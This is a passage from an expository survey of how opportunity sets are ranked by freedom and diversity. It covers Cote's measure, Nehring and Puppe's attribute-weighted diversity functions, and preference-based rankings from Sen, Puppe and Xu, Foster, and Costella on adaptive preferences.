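Cote's measure gives the same score to the two menus that caused van Hees's contradiction. Adding option 2 raises the score of {3, 4} by 0.52 but the score of {1, 3} by only 0.20, because the curves over 1 and 3 already cover much of the space around 2. The option nearest to 2 is one step away in both menus, so the measure violates restricted independence as well as the original independence axiom.

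The no-choice axiom still holds, because all single options have bell curves of the same size. Every additional option increases diversity, which is the stronger form of strict monotonicity. Cote also lists two properties that counting lacks. The first is that moving an option away from the others increases diversity, although the thesis proves only that diversity never falls. The second is that an option's contribution shrinks to zero as it approaches another option on the menu. Cote illustrates this with Sugden's example of an airline passenger who can choose between three cans of the same beer. The cans have different serial numbers and different places on the tray, so the passenger has some choice, but almost none compared with a choice between beer, wine and water.

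Cote defends the bell curve by arguing that similar options are good substitutes. If you can eat one apple, you lose little by not being able to eat another, nearly identical one. The curve over an option shows how well it can replace each of the other possible options, whether or not they are on the menu. A menu is then diverse if it has good substitutes for a large part of what a person might have wanted to do. This gives a reason to care about variety that the earlier rules lack, and it explains why a third can of beer adds so little.

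The measure works only if the dissimilarities can be represented as straight-line distances between points, which is not always possible. Suppose one option is at distance 1 from each of three others, and those three are at distance 2 from each other. The first option would have to lie exactly halfway between every two of the others, which is impossible with straight-line distances. Weitzman's measure can still be used here because it doesn't require representing the options as points in space.

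The width of the bell curves also matters. With neighbouring opinions one unit apart, the opinions 0 to 9 score 5.68 and {0, 10} scores 2.00. If we make the curves ten times as wide, the scores become 1.507 and 1.520, and the country that permits only the two extremes scores higher again. Multiplying all the distances by the same number never changes Weitzman's ranking, but it can change Cote's, so we have to know how far apart two options must be before they stop being good substitutes. Cote suggests measuring dissimilarity by how likely a person is to have a preference between two options. This fixes the unit, but no distance can then exceed 1. If the two extreme opinions are at distance 1 and the others are evenly spaced between them, we get the second pair of scores, and van Hees's objection applies again. Cote acknowledges that the properties of the measure do not require this particular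 curve. They do not determine its width either, so two people could accept all the properties and still disagree about which country has more freedom of speech.

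## Counting the features that a menu contains

Rules based on distance use given distances between options. We can instead start from what makes options alike. For example, a blue car and a red car are alike because both are cars. If we know which features the options share and how much each feature matters, we can calculate a menu's variety directly. Nehring and Puppe (2002) developed this idea in *A Theory of Diversity*, mainly with species conservation in mind, but it works for options of any kind.

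### Attributes and weights

Nehring and Puppe identify an attribute, meaning a feature that some options have, with the set of options that have it. If the only species are whales, rhinoceroses and sharks, "mammal" is the set {whale, rhinoceros}. Features that belong to exactly the same options count as one attribute, whose weight is the sum of their weights. Since sharks are the only fish in this example, being a fish is part of the attribute {shark}, along with every other feature that only sharks have.

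Each attribute A has a weight λ_A, which is zero or positive. The diversity of a set S is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its members has:

v(S) = the sum of λ_A over every attribute A that shares a member with S.

A function of this form is a diversity function. An attribute's weight counts only once, however many members of S have it. Suppose that "mammal" has weight 1, the features found only in whales have a total weight of 2, those found only in rhinoceroses also total 2, and those found only in sharks total 3. Each species scores 3. A whale and a shark share none of these features, so together they score 3 + 3 = 6. A whale and a rhinoceros score 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, because adding their scores counts "mammal" twice.

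### The train and the cars again

For the transport menus, let "train" have weight 1.1, "car" weight 1, and the colours blue and red weight 0.1 each.

| Menu | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| {train} | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| {blue car} or {red car} | 1 + 0.1 | 1.1 |
| {blue car, red car} | 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 1.2 |
| {train, red car} | 1.1 + 1 + 0.1 | 2.2 |
| {train, blue car, red car} | 1.1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 2.3 |

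All the one-option menus tie, so the no-choice axiom holds. The red car adds 1.1 to {train} but only 0.1 to {blue car}, so independence fails in exactly the case that made it look implausible. The choice of colour still counts for a little, whereas it counted for nothing when we grouped all cars together.

The result does not depend on these exact numbers. For the one-option menus to tie, the weight of "train" must equal the weight of "car" plus the weight of one colour. {train, red car} then outscores {blue car, red car} by the weight of "car". The result therefore holds for anyone who accepts the no-choice axiom and thinks that the two cars share a feature that matters and that the train lacks.

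Independence still holds when a new option shares no weighted attribute with anything on either of two menus, because the option then adds its whole score to both and their ranking stays the same. The axiom can fail only when the new option shares such an attribute with something already on one of the menus.

Unlike a yes-or-no similarity relation, the theory can also represent several degrees of difference. In van Hees's example of trains, a bus and a glass of wine, suppose "public transport" has weight 0.4, "train" and "bus" have 0.5 each, "wine" has 0.9 and each colour has 0.1. Each option scores 1 by itself. A menu with a blue train and a red train scores 1.1. Replacing the red train with a red bus raises the score to 1.6, and replacing it with a glass of red wine raises it to 2.

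### Other rules as special cases

Two opposite ways of valuing menus are both diversity functions. Nehring and Puppe (2003) point out in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies* that if no two options share an attribute, a menu's score is the sum of its options' scores. With equal weights, this is the counting rule. If the attributes are nested one inside another, the menu's score is that of the option with the most attributes.

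The indirect-utility rule has this nested form. For the diner who prefers fish to pasta and pasta to soup, let the attributes be "at least as good as soup", "at least as good as pasta" and "at least as good as fish", each with weight 1. Fish has all three attributes, pasta two and soup one. So {fish} scores 3, {pasta, soup} scores 2, and all three dishes together score 3. Those who count options and those who look only at the best one can then be seen as disagreeing about which attributes matter.

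*Query Answering under Volume-Based Diversity Functions* (2025) shows that we can rewrite any diversity function as a volume. Each attribute gets a region whose size equals its weight, each option covers the regions of its attributes, and a menu's diversity is the total volume that its options cover. Carter's and Cote's measures both have this form, though they seemed to have little to do with attributes. In Carter's measure, the attributes of an action are the cells of space and time that it affects, which is why overlaps count once. Cote's measure in effect generates weights from distances, because an attribute's weight is the volume that lies under the bell curves of all the options that have it and under no other curves.

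Pattanaik and Xu's rule also fits if similarity is transitive, because each group of similar options can be treated as an attribute of weight 1. The rule does not fit in general, because the 9:40 bus added more to {9:00, 9:20} than to {9:20}, which no diversity function allows.

### Diminishing returns

When we add an option x to a set S, the score rises by the total weight of the attributes that x has and nothing in S has. A larger set already has all the attributes of a smaller set inside it, and perhaps more, so x has fewer new attributes to contribute. If S is part of T, then

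v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {x}) − v(T).

A count of features is submodular, which means that an option never adds more to a menu than to a smaller menu contained in it. For example, the red car adds 1.1 to {train} but only 0.1 to {train, blue car}. Nehring and Puppe point out that Weitzman's general measure is not submodular. For holidays of one, two and three weeks, Weitzman's measure gives {1, 2} a score of 1 and {1, 2, 3} a score of 3. The three-week holiday therefore adds 2 to {1, 2}, although it adds only 1 to {2}.

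### Recovering the weights

We can work out the weights from the scores alone. Removing the red car from the full transport menu lowers the score from 2.3 to 2.2, so the attributes that only the red car has must weigh 0.1. The same is true of the blue car. Removing both cars lowers the score by 1.2, to 1.1. The two colours account for 0.2 of this, so the attributes that both cars have and the train lacks must weigh 1.

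The general formula, which mathematicians call conjugate Möbius inversion, adds and subtracts scores in the same way. If X is the set of all options, then

λ_A = the sum of (−1)^(|A| − |S| + 1) × v(X − S) over every subset S of A, including the empty set and A itself.

Every function that gives the empty set a score of zero has exactly one set of weights that reproduces it. Some of these weights may be negative, in which case the function is not a diversity function. The weights are all non-negative if and only if adding options never lowers the score and the function is totally submodular, a stronger condition than submodularity that applies to any number of sets at once.

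Foster's rule of counting options up to a ceiling shows that the sizes of a diversity function's scores must be meaningful, not just their order. With three options and a ceiling of two, menus of one, two and three options score 1, 2 and 2. Returns diminish, but the formula gives a weight of −1 to the attribute that all three options share. If we change the scores to 2, 3 and 3, the ranking stays the same but no weight is negative, because each pair of options shares an attribute of weight 1 that the third lacks, and no other attribute has any weight.

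Nehring and Puppe interpret the weights on attributes through choices under risk. Suppose a conservation policy leads to different sets of surviving species with different probabilities, and a person ranks policies by their expected utility. The utility function is a diversity function exactly when the person weakly prefers policy A to policy B whenever every conceivable attribute is at least as likely to survive under A as under B. The weights then describe which gambles the person would accept, such as how large a chance of losing all mammals they would take to save all fish.

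### From attributes to distances

A diversity function also gives us distances. The distance from x to y is what x would add if y were the only other option:

d(x, y) = v({x, y}) − v({y}).

The distance from x to y is the total weight of the attributes that x has and y lacks. The distance from the train to the blue car is 1.1, and the distance from the red car to the blue car is 0.1. Going from x to y through a third option z is never shorter, because each attribute that x has and y lacks must be lost either between x and z or between z and y.

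The distance from one option to another can differ from the distance back. Suppose that passengers can work on the train, and that this feature adds a weight of 0.5. The distance from the train to the blue car is now 1.6, while the distance from the blue car to the train is still 1.1. The two distances are equal for every pair of options if and only if all single options have the same score, which is exactly what the no-choice axiom requires. Someone who ranks {walk home} above {hop home}, as Sen does, can still use the theory, but only with distances that depend on the direction.

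### When distances are enough

The distances between pairs of options do not generally determine the diversity of a menu. Suppose good pay, short hours and job security have weight 1 each, and each of three jobs offers a different two of them. Each job scores 2, any two jobs score 3, and every distance is 1. All three jobs together also score 3, since any two provide all three advantages. Now take three other jobs that all offer good pay, each with one further advantage of its own, also of weight 1. Each job again scores 2, any two score 3, and every distance is 1, but all three together score 4.

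Distances are enough to score a menu if the attributes form a tree, so that whenever two attributes overlap, one lies within the other, as "mammal" lies within "vertebrate". A new option then adds its distance from the nearest existing one, as in Weitzman's recursion. Distances are also enough if we can arrange the options in a line so that each attribute covers an unbroken stretch. We then score a menu by starting with the score of its first option and adding each later option's distance from the one before it.

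The three species stop forming a tree if "ocean-living" matters as well as "mammal", because whales have both attributes, while rhinoceroses have only "mammal" and sharks only "ocean-living". But they form a line in the order rhinoceros, whale, shark. Suppose "ocean-living" has a weight of 1, and the weights peculiar to whales and to sharks each fall by 1. Each species still scores 3, and the distance from the whale to either neighbour is 2. Adding the distances along the line to the rhinoceros's score gives the correct total, 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. If we instead start with the rhinoceros and the shark, which together score 6, and add the whale's distance from its nearest neighbour, we get 8. This is too high because the rhinoceros already has "mammal" and the shark already has "ocean-living".

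Van Hees's contradiction about holidays in Greece arose in the same way. If the attributes are "at least two weeks", "at least three", "at least four", "at most one week", "at most two" and "at most three", all with weight 1, then each holiday has three of them. The two-week holiday adds 1 to the score of {3, 4} and nothing to that of {1, 3}, so restricted independence fails, as it does under Cote's measure. The menus {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} then score 5 each, and the contradiction disappears.

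Nehring and Puppe's main theorem covers every other structure. A family of attributes has a cycle if we can arrange three or more options in a ring so that each option and the next share an attribute that no other option in the ring has. The first three jobs form such a ring. Three options on a line cannot, because the middle option has every attribute that the outer two share. If the family has no cycles, then for any choice of weights, the distances and the scores of single options determine the diversity of every set, and greater distances never reduce diversity. Under a mild extra condition, only families without cycles have this property.

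Cycles are common when options differ in several ways. Nehring and Puppe's example uses points of a four-dimensional cube, which can represent jobs with four yes-or-no features.

| Job | Full-time | Abroad | Outdoors | At night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | No | No | No | No |
| b | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| c | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| x | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| y | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In both {a, b, c, x} and {a, b, c, y}, any two jobs differ in exactly two features, so no rule based only on these distances could distinguish the menus. But the first menu has both a yes and a no for every feature, while no job on the second offers work abroad. If each yes and each no has weight 1, the first menu scores 8 and the second scores 7.

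This result is a problem for distance-based measures of freedom, because careers and ways of life are more like these jobs than like species on a family tree. In a footnote to their paper on lines and trees, Nehring and Puppe call these structures "less natural" for measuring opportunity and cite their own paper in preparation, "Diversity and the metric of opportunity". Their later survey mentions the range of lifestyles open to a person as a reason to study diversity, but its reference list does not include that paper, and the applications it works out concern species.

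### How many weights there are

The disadvantage of going back to attributes is that there can be far more of them than distances. Every non-empty set of options is a possible attribute, so n options have 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes. Ten options have 1,023 possible attributes but at most 90 distances, counting both directions. Twenty options have more than a million possible attributes but at most 380 distances.

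Nehring and Puppe reduce the number of possible attributes by requiring the relevant ones to follow a pattern. If the options lie on a line, only unbroken stretches of the line count. This admits "weighs between 3 and 5 kilograms" and excludes "weighs an odd number of grams". Ten options then have 55 possible attributes. If "mammal" and "ocean-living" are relevant, so is "ocean-living mammal", but "mammal or ocean-living" is artificial, and we can ignore it.

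With four yes-or-no features, there are 16 possible jobs and 65,535 possible attributes. If we admit only attributes that fix some features and leave the others open, such as "abroad and full-time", 81 remain. If we also assume that the weight of a combination is the product of a separate weight for each feature, 12 numbers are enough to determine all the weights. These simplifications make the theory usable, but each is a substantive assumption. The last one, for instance, means that we can't give the combination of night work and outdoor work more or less weight than the product of their separate weights.

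### Choosing the attributes and weights

Someone has to choose the weights, even if there are only a few. Bervoets and Gravel object that the theory requires someone to select the relevant attributes and weight them on a scale where the sizes of the numbers are meaningful. They doubt that biology can supply such weights, for the same reason they doubt it can supply exact distances.

We needed very little information about weights to rank the train and the two cars, but we need much more for other comparisons. If each colour has a weight of 0.1, a menu of 13 differently coloured cars scores 2.3 and ranks above a menu of a train and a car. If we reduce the weight of each colour to 0.01 and that of the train to 1.01, it takes 103 differently coloured cars to rank above the train and the car.

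Van Hees's example of free speech is just as sensitive to the choice of weights. Let each possible cut-off on the scale from 0 to 10, such as "at least 4" or "at most 7", be an attribute of weight 1, and let each opinion have an extra weight w. The country that permits only the two extremes scores 20 + 2w. The country that permits everything except the extreme right scores 19 + 10w. The second has more freedom of speech if w is above one eighth, and less if w is below it. Most people are sure that the second country is freer, so they could use this judgement to rule out small values of w. But if we use our judgements about freedom to set the weights, the weights are not independent evidence for those judgements.

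We could avoid weights by ranking one menu at least as high as another only if it has every attribute the other has. Galindo and Ülkü (2020), in *Diversity relations over menus*, study a ranking of this kind for options that fall into separate categories. Many menus then cannot be ranked against each other. For example, {train, red car} has no blue option, so it does not rank above {blue car, red car} unless we first decide that colour is irrelevant.

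Choosing which attributes are relevant can matter as much as weighting them. Ammann and Puppe (2025), in *Preference diversity*, apply the theory to committees whose members rank the same candidates. Suppose three members rank candidates a, b and c in the orders abc, acb and cab, and a fourth member with the order cba joins. If the relevant attributes are members' first choices, the new member adds no diversity, because the third member already ranks c first. If they are members' rankings of pairs of candidates, the new member adds diversity, because nobody else ranks b above a. But by this second standard, two members with exactly opposite rankings are already as diverse as any committee can be, however many candidates there are. Ammann and Puppe compare eight such sets of attributes, and which one is suitable depends on the committee's purpose.

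Philosophers disagree about whether all this makes diversity a value judgement. Carter and Michael Garnett argue that any assessment of how different two options are must be value-laden, because it presupposes a view about which differences matter. Cote replies that facts about people's preferences can settle which differences matter. Weights can be based on such facts too. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025), which applies the theory to competing technologies, defines the weight of an attribute as the total value consumers assign to it. One could also read a weight as the probability that a person will come to want the attribute.

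Cote's reply shows that a person can apply a measure without making value judgements once somebody has specified what the weights should represent, but not that the specification itself is neutral. Weighting attributes by their total value to consumers, for example, gives more influence to people with stronger or more expensive tastes, and a minority's favourite attribute may get almost no weight. That may be acceptable for predicting which products will sell, but it needs justification for measuring how free somebody is.

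The weights can also include judgements about how good the options are. If "car" has weight 1 and "reliable" has weight 0.5, the sound car scores 1.5, the car with the defective gearbox scores 1, and the two together score 1.5, so the defective car adds nothing, as Sen thought. Being beheaded at dawn also adds nothing if its attributes have no weight. If the menu has only the sound car, adding a train with its own weight would still raise the score more than adding a second sound car of another colour. The theory can agree with Sen, and with Pattanaik and Xu, about their examples, which none of the earlier rules could do. But {defective car} now ranks below {sound car}, so we have to give up the no-choice axiom, and the score no longer measures variety alone.

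This flexibility makes the theory useful for stating disagreements but poor at settling them. Two people who disagree about the defective car can each choose weights that give the answer they want. The theory does rule out some views, such as the view that an option can add more to a larger menu than to a smaller one contained in it. Otherwise, its answers depend on which features are worth having on a menu, and people with different preferences will list different features.

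## Whose preferences decide which options matter

A ranking that considers the quality of options has to use somebody's preferences. Sen uses the preferences of the person whose freedom we are measuring. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden use the preferences that a reasonable person might have in the same position. Clemens Puppe works out which options matter from the freedom ranking itself, without starting from preferences.

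### The person's own preferences

In 1991 Sen proposed a ranking of menus that uses only the person's own preferences. As Foster describes it, menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if we can pair each option in B with an option in A that the person likes at least as much, without using any option in A twice. For the diner who prefers fish to pasta and pasta to soup, {fish, soup} offers more than {pasta, soup}, because we can pair pasta with fish and soup with soup. But {fish} and {pasta, soup} are not ranked, because we can pair fish with only one of the other dishes, and neither is as good as fish. With five options in strict order of preference, the method leaves about 15 per cent of all pairs of menus unranked.

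The ranking puts {walk home} above {hop home}, as Sen wanted. But it also puts {walk home, hop home} above {walk home}, because the two options in the first set can't be paired one-to-one with the single option in the second. It also counts the addition of a car with a defective gearbox as a gain in freedom, which Sen denies. Sen later tried to avoid this with a stricter condition. Set A offers strictly more freedom than set B only if A's best option is better than B's best, A's second-best is better than B's second-best, and so on. Adding hopping to walking then doesn't increase freedom, but neither does adding cycling, unless the person would rather cycle than walk.

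### Combining quality with number

In 1994, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied four rules that use a person's preferences together with the number of options:

- Best first: compare the best options, and use the number of options to break ties.
- Number first: compare the number of options, and use the best options to break ties.
- Both: A offers at least as much as B only if it does so by both criteria.
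- Leximax: compare the best options, then the second-best, and so on until there is a difference. If one menu runs out of options first, the other ranks higher.

| Rule | {fish} or {pasta, soup} | {fish, pasta} or {fish, soup} |
|---|---|---|
| Best first | {fish} | Equal |
| Number first | {pasta, soup} | Equal |
| Both | Not ranked | Equal |
| Leximax | {fish} | {fish, pasta} |

Under all four rules, adding any option to a menu increases freedom. In *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, Potoms and Lauwers (2012) object to this with a version of Sen's beheading example, in which someone with twelve equally good options gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. They propose comparing menus by their best options first and, if those tie, counting only the options tied for best. Losing one of the twelve good options then reduces freedom, and gaining the thirteenth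 makes no difference.

The drawback is that the rule counts only exact ties. If the person even slightly prefers one of the twelve, the other eleven add nothing, and the rule gives the same answer as the indirect-utility rule. Potoms and Lauwers reply that when there are many possible options, people may regard many as "(almost) equally good". But being almost equally good is not transitive, for the same reason that similarity isn't, and the rule needs a transitive ordering.

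Foster objects more generally that if a person's preferences are fixed and known, we need some explanation of why the options they would never choose have any value. Without one, counting the number of options as well as their quality looks ad hoc.

### What a reasonable person might want

Jones and Sugden proposed in 1982 that an option can matter because a reasonable person in the chooser's position might choose it, even if the chooser wouldn't. Their reference preferences are all the preference orderings a reasonable person could have in that position. An option is significant on a menu if at least one of these orderings ranks it strictly above everything else on the menu. Under their two principles, adding a significant option increases freedom and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. They also proved that these principles conflict with the no-choice axiom whenever all reasonable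 people agree in preferring one option to another.

Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, use the same kind of reference set to derive counting rules. Let M(A) be the set of options in A that are best, or tied for best, under at least one reference ordering. The first rule compares menus by the size of M(A). The second rule compares A with B in the same way, but first removes from M(A) any option that is worse than something in B under every reference ordering, and does the same for M(B) relative to A.

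If every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, the two rules give these results.

| Menus | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| {walk} or {hop} | Equal | {walk} |
| {walk, hop} or {walk} | Equal | Equal |
| {walk, hop} or {hop} | Equal | {walk, hop} |

The first rule satisfies the no-choice axiom, so it has the strange implication that someone who can only hop gains nothing from also being able to walk. The second rule gives Sen's answer in every row. The results are the same in the gearbox case, with the sound car in place of walking and the defective one in place of hopping.

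Neither rule accounts for variety. Suppose some reasonable travellers prefer trains, others prefer cars, and nobody cares about colour. The blue car and the red car are then tied for best in {blue car, red car}, so both count, and this menu ties with {train, red car}. Jones and Sugden's definition gives a better answer here because it requires an option to be strictly best, so the train is a significant addition to {red car} but the blue car is not.

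Barberà and colleagues point out that this leaves open who counts as reasonable. They also mention an interpretation in which the reference set contains the preferences that people in the society actually have. If the set contains only reasonable preferences, it may leave out those of the person whose freedom we are measuring. For example, if no reference ordering ranks hopping home above walking, someone who would rather hop gains no freedom, by this measure, from being allowed to. Sen's approach avoids this problem because it uses that person's own preferences.

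### Essential options

Puppe, in a 1996 paper, defines which options matter without mentioning preferences. An option x is essential on menu A if removing it reduces freedom:

A ≻ A − {x}.

Which options are essential depends on the freedom ranking we start with. Under the counting rule, every option is essential, including the defective car. Under the indirect-utility rule, an option is essential only if it is strictly better than everything else on the menu.

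Puppe's main axiom is that every menu contains at least one essential option. (By convention, any menu offers more freedom than having no options at all.) The axiom looks mild, but it connects two of Sen's judgements:

- Suppose that the defective car adds nothing, so {sound car, defective car} ∼ {sound car}.
- The defective car is then not essential on the menu with both cars, so the sound car must be. This means that {sound car, defective car} ≻ {defective car}.
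- By transitivity, {sound car} ≻ {defective car}.

Anyone who accepts Puppe's axiom and agrees with Sen about the gearbox must therefore reject the no-choice axiom. Pattanaik and Xu's first rule satisfies the no-choice axiom but violates Puppe's. Removing either option from {walk, hop} leaves the count at one, so neither option is essential.

Puppe adds two more axioms: a menu offers at least as much freedom as any part of it, and exactly as much as its essential options alone. Adding menu B to menu A therefore leaves freedom unchanged exactly when every essential option of A ∪ B is already in A.

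This approach can lead back to reference preferences. Suppose that any option that adds freedom to a menu also adds freedom to every smaller menu contained in it. Barberà and colleagues report that Nehring and Puppe used a theorem of Kreps's to show that we can then find a set of preference orderings behind the ranking. Adding menu B to menu A adds no freedom exactly when, under each of these orderings, every option in B has something at least as good in A. So if someone judges that hopping adds nothing to walking, none of the orderings behind that judgement can put hopping above walking. More than one set of orderings may fit the same ranking. We also can't use the method to decide whose freedom ranking to start with, so it makes a person's judgements about freedom more systematic but gives them no independent support.

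### Counting essential options

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, turn the idea into a rule for comparing any two menus. We combine the menus, find the options that are essential on the combined menu, and count how many of them each menu has. With E(A ∪ B) for the set of essential options on the combined menu, the rule is

A ≽ B if and only if |E(A ∪ B) ∩ A| ≥ |E(A ∪ B) ∩ B|.

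If walking is the only essential option in {walk, hop}, then {walk} ranks above {hop}, with one essential option to zero, and ties with {walk, hop} at one each. The rule is the same as the counting rule if every option is always essential, and the same as the indirect-utility rule if every menu has exactly one essential option.

Puppe and Xu's rule differs from Pattanaik and Xu's second rule because it counts an option only if some reasonable person prefers it to everything else on both menus. Suppose four reasonable people rank five novels in the orders xabyz, xyzba, azybx and byxza, and we compare {x, y, z} with {a, b}. Each novel is someone's favourite on its own menu, and none is worse, in everyone's opinion, than something on the other menu. Pattanaik and Xu therefore count three options against two. But only x, a and b are anyone's favourite of all five, so Puppe and Xu count one against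 two.

Both rules can go round in a circle. Puppe and Xu give an abstract example, which we can fill in with vehicles. Every reasonable traveller would rather have a certain new car than any of three worn-out cars. Some would choose the train over everything else, and some would choose the bus. If the new car is not available, each of the worn-out cars is somebody's favourite. Treating an option as essential if it is someone's favourite, we get:

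- {three worn-out cars} ≻ {train, bus}, by three to two
- {train, bus} ≻ {new car}, by two to one
- {new car} ≻ {three worn-out cars}, by one to zero

Pattanaik and Xu's second rule gives the same counts here, so it isn't transitive either, although Barberà and colleagues call it an ordering.

Puppe and Xu show that their rule is transitive exactly when two conditions hold. First, an option that is essential on a menu remains essential on any smaller menu that contains it. Second, if two options are both essential on some menu, then on any larger menu either both are essential or neither is. The example violates the second condition, because adding the new car makes the worn-out cars inessential but not the train. Together, the conditions imply that the essential options on every menu are those that are best, or tied for best, under a single ordering. The rule then compares two menus by their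 best options and, if those tie, by the number of options tied for best. Potoms and Lauwers propose this same rule.

The result means that counting the options that different reasonable people would choose gives a transitive ranking only if, together, those people choose as one person with a single preference ordering would. Puppe and Xu point out that this ordering need not be anyone's actual preferences. If the reference set contains every possible ordering, every option is essential, and the single ordering treats all options as equally good. The ranking is also transitive for someone who can only tell whether an option is at least as good as the status quo, because their ordering has just two levels. Outside such cases, we have to give up either transitivity or the idea that the number of essential options is enough to rank sets by freedom. Puppe and Xu suggest that rankings of freedom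 need more information, for instance about how similar the options are.

### Agreement among all the reference preferences

Foster avoids the circles by comparing best options instead of counting. Under the effective-freedom ranking, A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if, for every ordering in the reference set, A's best option is at least as good as B's. The ranking is transitive because it requires several indirect-utility rules to agree, and each of those rules is transitive. When they disagree, it leaves the menus unranked.

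How often they disagree depends on the reference set. The table starts with one diner's ordering, adds the ordering of someone who likes pasta best and then fish, and finally includes all six possible orderings of the three dishes.

| Reference preferences | {fish} or {pasta, soup} | {fish, pasta} or {fish, soup} | {fish, pasta, soup} or {fish, pasta} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, pasta, soup | {fish} | Equal | Equal |
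| The same, and pasta, fish, soup | Not ranked | {fish, pasta} | Equal |
| All six orderings | Not ranked | Not ranked | {fish, pasta, soup} |

With one ordering, this is the indirect-utility rule. With all possible orderings, A offers at least as much freedom as B only if A contains everything in B. If B had an option that A lacked, some ordering would rank that option first, and B's best option would then rank above A's.

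One menu can be better than another under every reference ordering even when no option is better than another under all of them. In Foster's example, Kamala loves films with dance scenes on some evenings and films with fights on others. From best to worst, she ranks four films w, x, y, z on the first kind of evening and z, y, x, w on the second. No film is better than any other on both kinds of evening, but {w, z} offers more effective freedom than {x, y} because it contains her favourite film for each kind.

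The ranking gives Sen's answers about hopping and the gearbox if all the reference preferences agree about which option is worse. It also gives the usual answer about the train and the two cars if some people prefer trains and nobody cares about colour, because {train, red car} is then at least as good as {blue car, red car} for everyone and better for those who prefer trains. But if even one reference ordering puts the blue car first, the ranking does not compare the two menus. Barberà and colleagues therefore find agreement among all the orderings more plausible as a sufficient condition for greater freedom than as a necessary one.

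Foster also shows how to rank the remaining pairs. The effective menu of A contains every possible option, available or not, that is no better than something in A under each reference ordering. Counting the options on effective menus gives a complete ranking that never contradicts the effective-freedom ranking. It is the same as the indirect-utility rule when there is one reference ordering, and the same as the counting rule when every possible ordering is a reference ordering. However, the count includes options that the person does not have, so it depends on how finely we describe those options. If we list ten ways of hopping home instead of one, everyone who can walk gets a higher score, which may put them above someone who can only take the train.

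Sen proposed a stricter ranking, under which A ranks at least as high as B only if a single option in A is at least as good as everything in B according to every reference ordering. Under this ranking, we can't even compare {engineering, teaching} with itself if reasonable people disagree about which career is better. Foster thinks this ranking makes sense if people have to choose an option before they know which preferences they will have.

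### Weighing value and variety together

The weighted volume proposed by Fayard and colleagues is a different way to combine quality with variety. It applies to the region of all the levels, of health and mobility for instance, that a menu puts within reach. If v(x) is the value that the person places on a life with levels x, the menu's score is

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(x)) dx,

taken over the whole region. The function φ represents the person's attitude to freedom. If φ rises steeply with value, the best lives count for most of the score, and if it rises slowly, the range of lives matters more.

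Their main example has two dimensions, and the value of a life is the sum of its two levels. Menu A has one option, (10, 3). Menu B has eight options: (1, 8), (2, 7) and so on to (8, 1). Menu C has two, (2, 10) and (5, 5).

| Score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best option | 13 | 9 | 12 | A, C, B |
| φ(v) = v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | A, C, B |
| φ(v) = v | 195 | 204 | 210 | C, B, A |
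| φ(v) = √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | B, C, A |
| Value below which every life is within reach | 3 | 8 | 5 | B, C, A |

The first and last rows are the two extremes that the measure is meant to compromise between. Someone who cares only about the result uses the first. Someone who cares only about variety might use the last, on which a person is free to reach a level of well-being only if every kind of life at that level is open to them. (The paper's text gives B a score of 7 on this measure, but the correct value is 8, and the paper's table is based on it.)

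An option that is no better than an existing one on any dimension adds nothing. This matches Sen's answer about hopping and usually about the gearbox, but the defective car does add something if price is one of the dimensions and it is cheaper. The person's preferences affect how much a new option adds, but not whether it adds anything. They also affect comparisons between people, since two people with the same menu can get different scores if they value lives differently or have different attitudes to freedom. Fayard and colleagues leave the question of how to find out someone's φ to future work.

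Wulf Gaertner and Xu earlier combined value and variety by measuring how far a menu extends beyond a reference standard of living. If the standard lies inside the menu's region, the score is the distance from it to the nearest point on the region's edge. Fayard and colleagues object that adding a valuable option elsewhere on the edge may leave the score unchanged.

### People who learn to want little

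If freedom depends on a person's own preferences, people who lose an option can regain their freedom by ceasing to want the option. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, calls this the challenge from adaptive preferences, or CAP. In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans all medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming.

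Costella applies Puppe and Xu's rule to this case, taking the essential options to be those Bob likes best. By his old preferences, {doctor, farmer} beats {farmer} by one to zero. By his new preferences, farming is the only essential option and is on both menus, so the menus tie, and the ban seems not to have reduced his freedom.

The four rules that combine quality with number pass this test, but only because one menu contains the other and the rules count every additional option. All four rank {doctor} above {farmer} before Bob adapts and below it afterwards.

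Reference preferences can avoid this problem, since a reasonable person might still want to be a doctor whatever Bob now thinks. But someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and Costella doubts that any definition based on their content will win general agreement. Using the preferences that people in Bob's society actually have does not help if everyone has adapted to the ban. Constanze Binder suggested deriving a person's reasonable preferences from their own deeper values. One option ranks above another if it ranks at least as high on all these values, and the reasonable preferences are all the complete orderings that fit this partial ranking. Costella objects that people may not know how the options rank on each of their values, and that anyone else would find this even harder to work out.

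Costella's own solution keeps Bob's actual preferences but uses them differently. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Costella argues that one reason to value choice is that people express who they are by choosing one thing and rejecting others. An option adds to this self-expressive value if it meets three conditions:

- The person can compare it, all things considered, with their favourite option on the menu.
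- They are not indifferent between the two.
- It is not worse than the favourite according to every one of the cares and concerns that bear on the choice.

Bob now prefers farming, but being a doctor is still better in some ways he cares about. Costella reviews several philosophical accounts of adaptive preferences, including Jon Elster's and Ben Colburn's, and finds that none of them implies a change in how Bob ranks the two jobs by each separate concern. On some accounts, he only changes how much weight he gives each concern. Being a doctor therefore still counts, and {doctor, farmer} beats {farmer} by two to one both before and after he adapts. If hopping home and the defective car have no redeeming feature, they fail the third condition and add nothing. A ranking based on a person's actual preferences can therefore escape CAP by measuring self-expressive value, since it can then count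 an option the person likes less than their favourite.

This solution is closer to the reference-preference approach than Costella suggests. The third condition requires at least one of Bob's concerns to rank the option as high as his favourite, so the concerns function much like a set of reference orderings. The solution needs less information than Binder's proposal, because we only have to know whether all the concerns count against an option.

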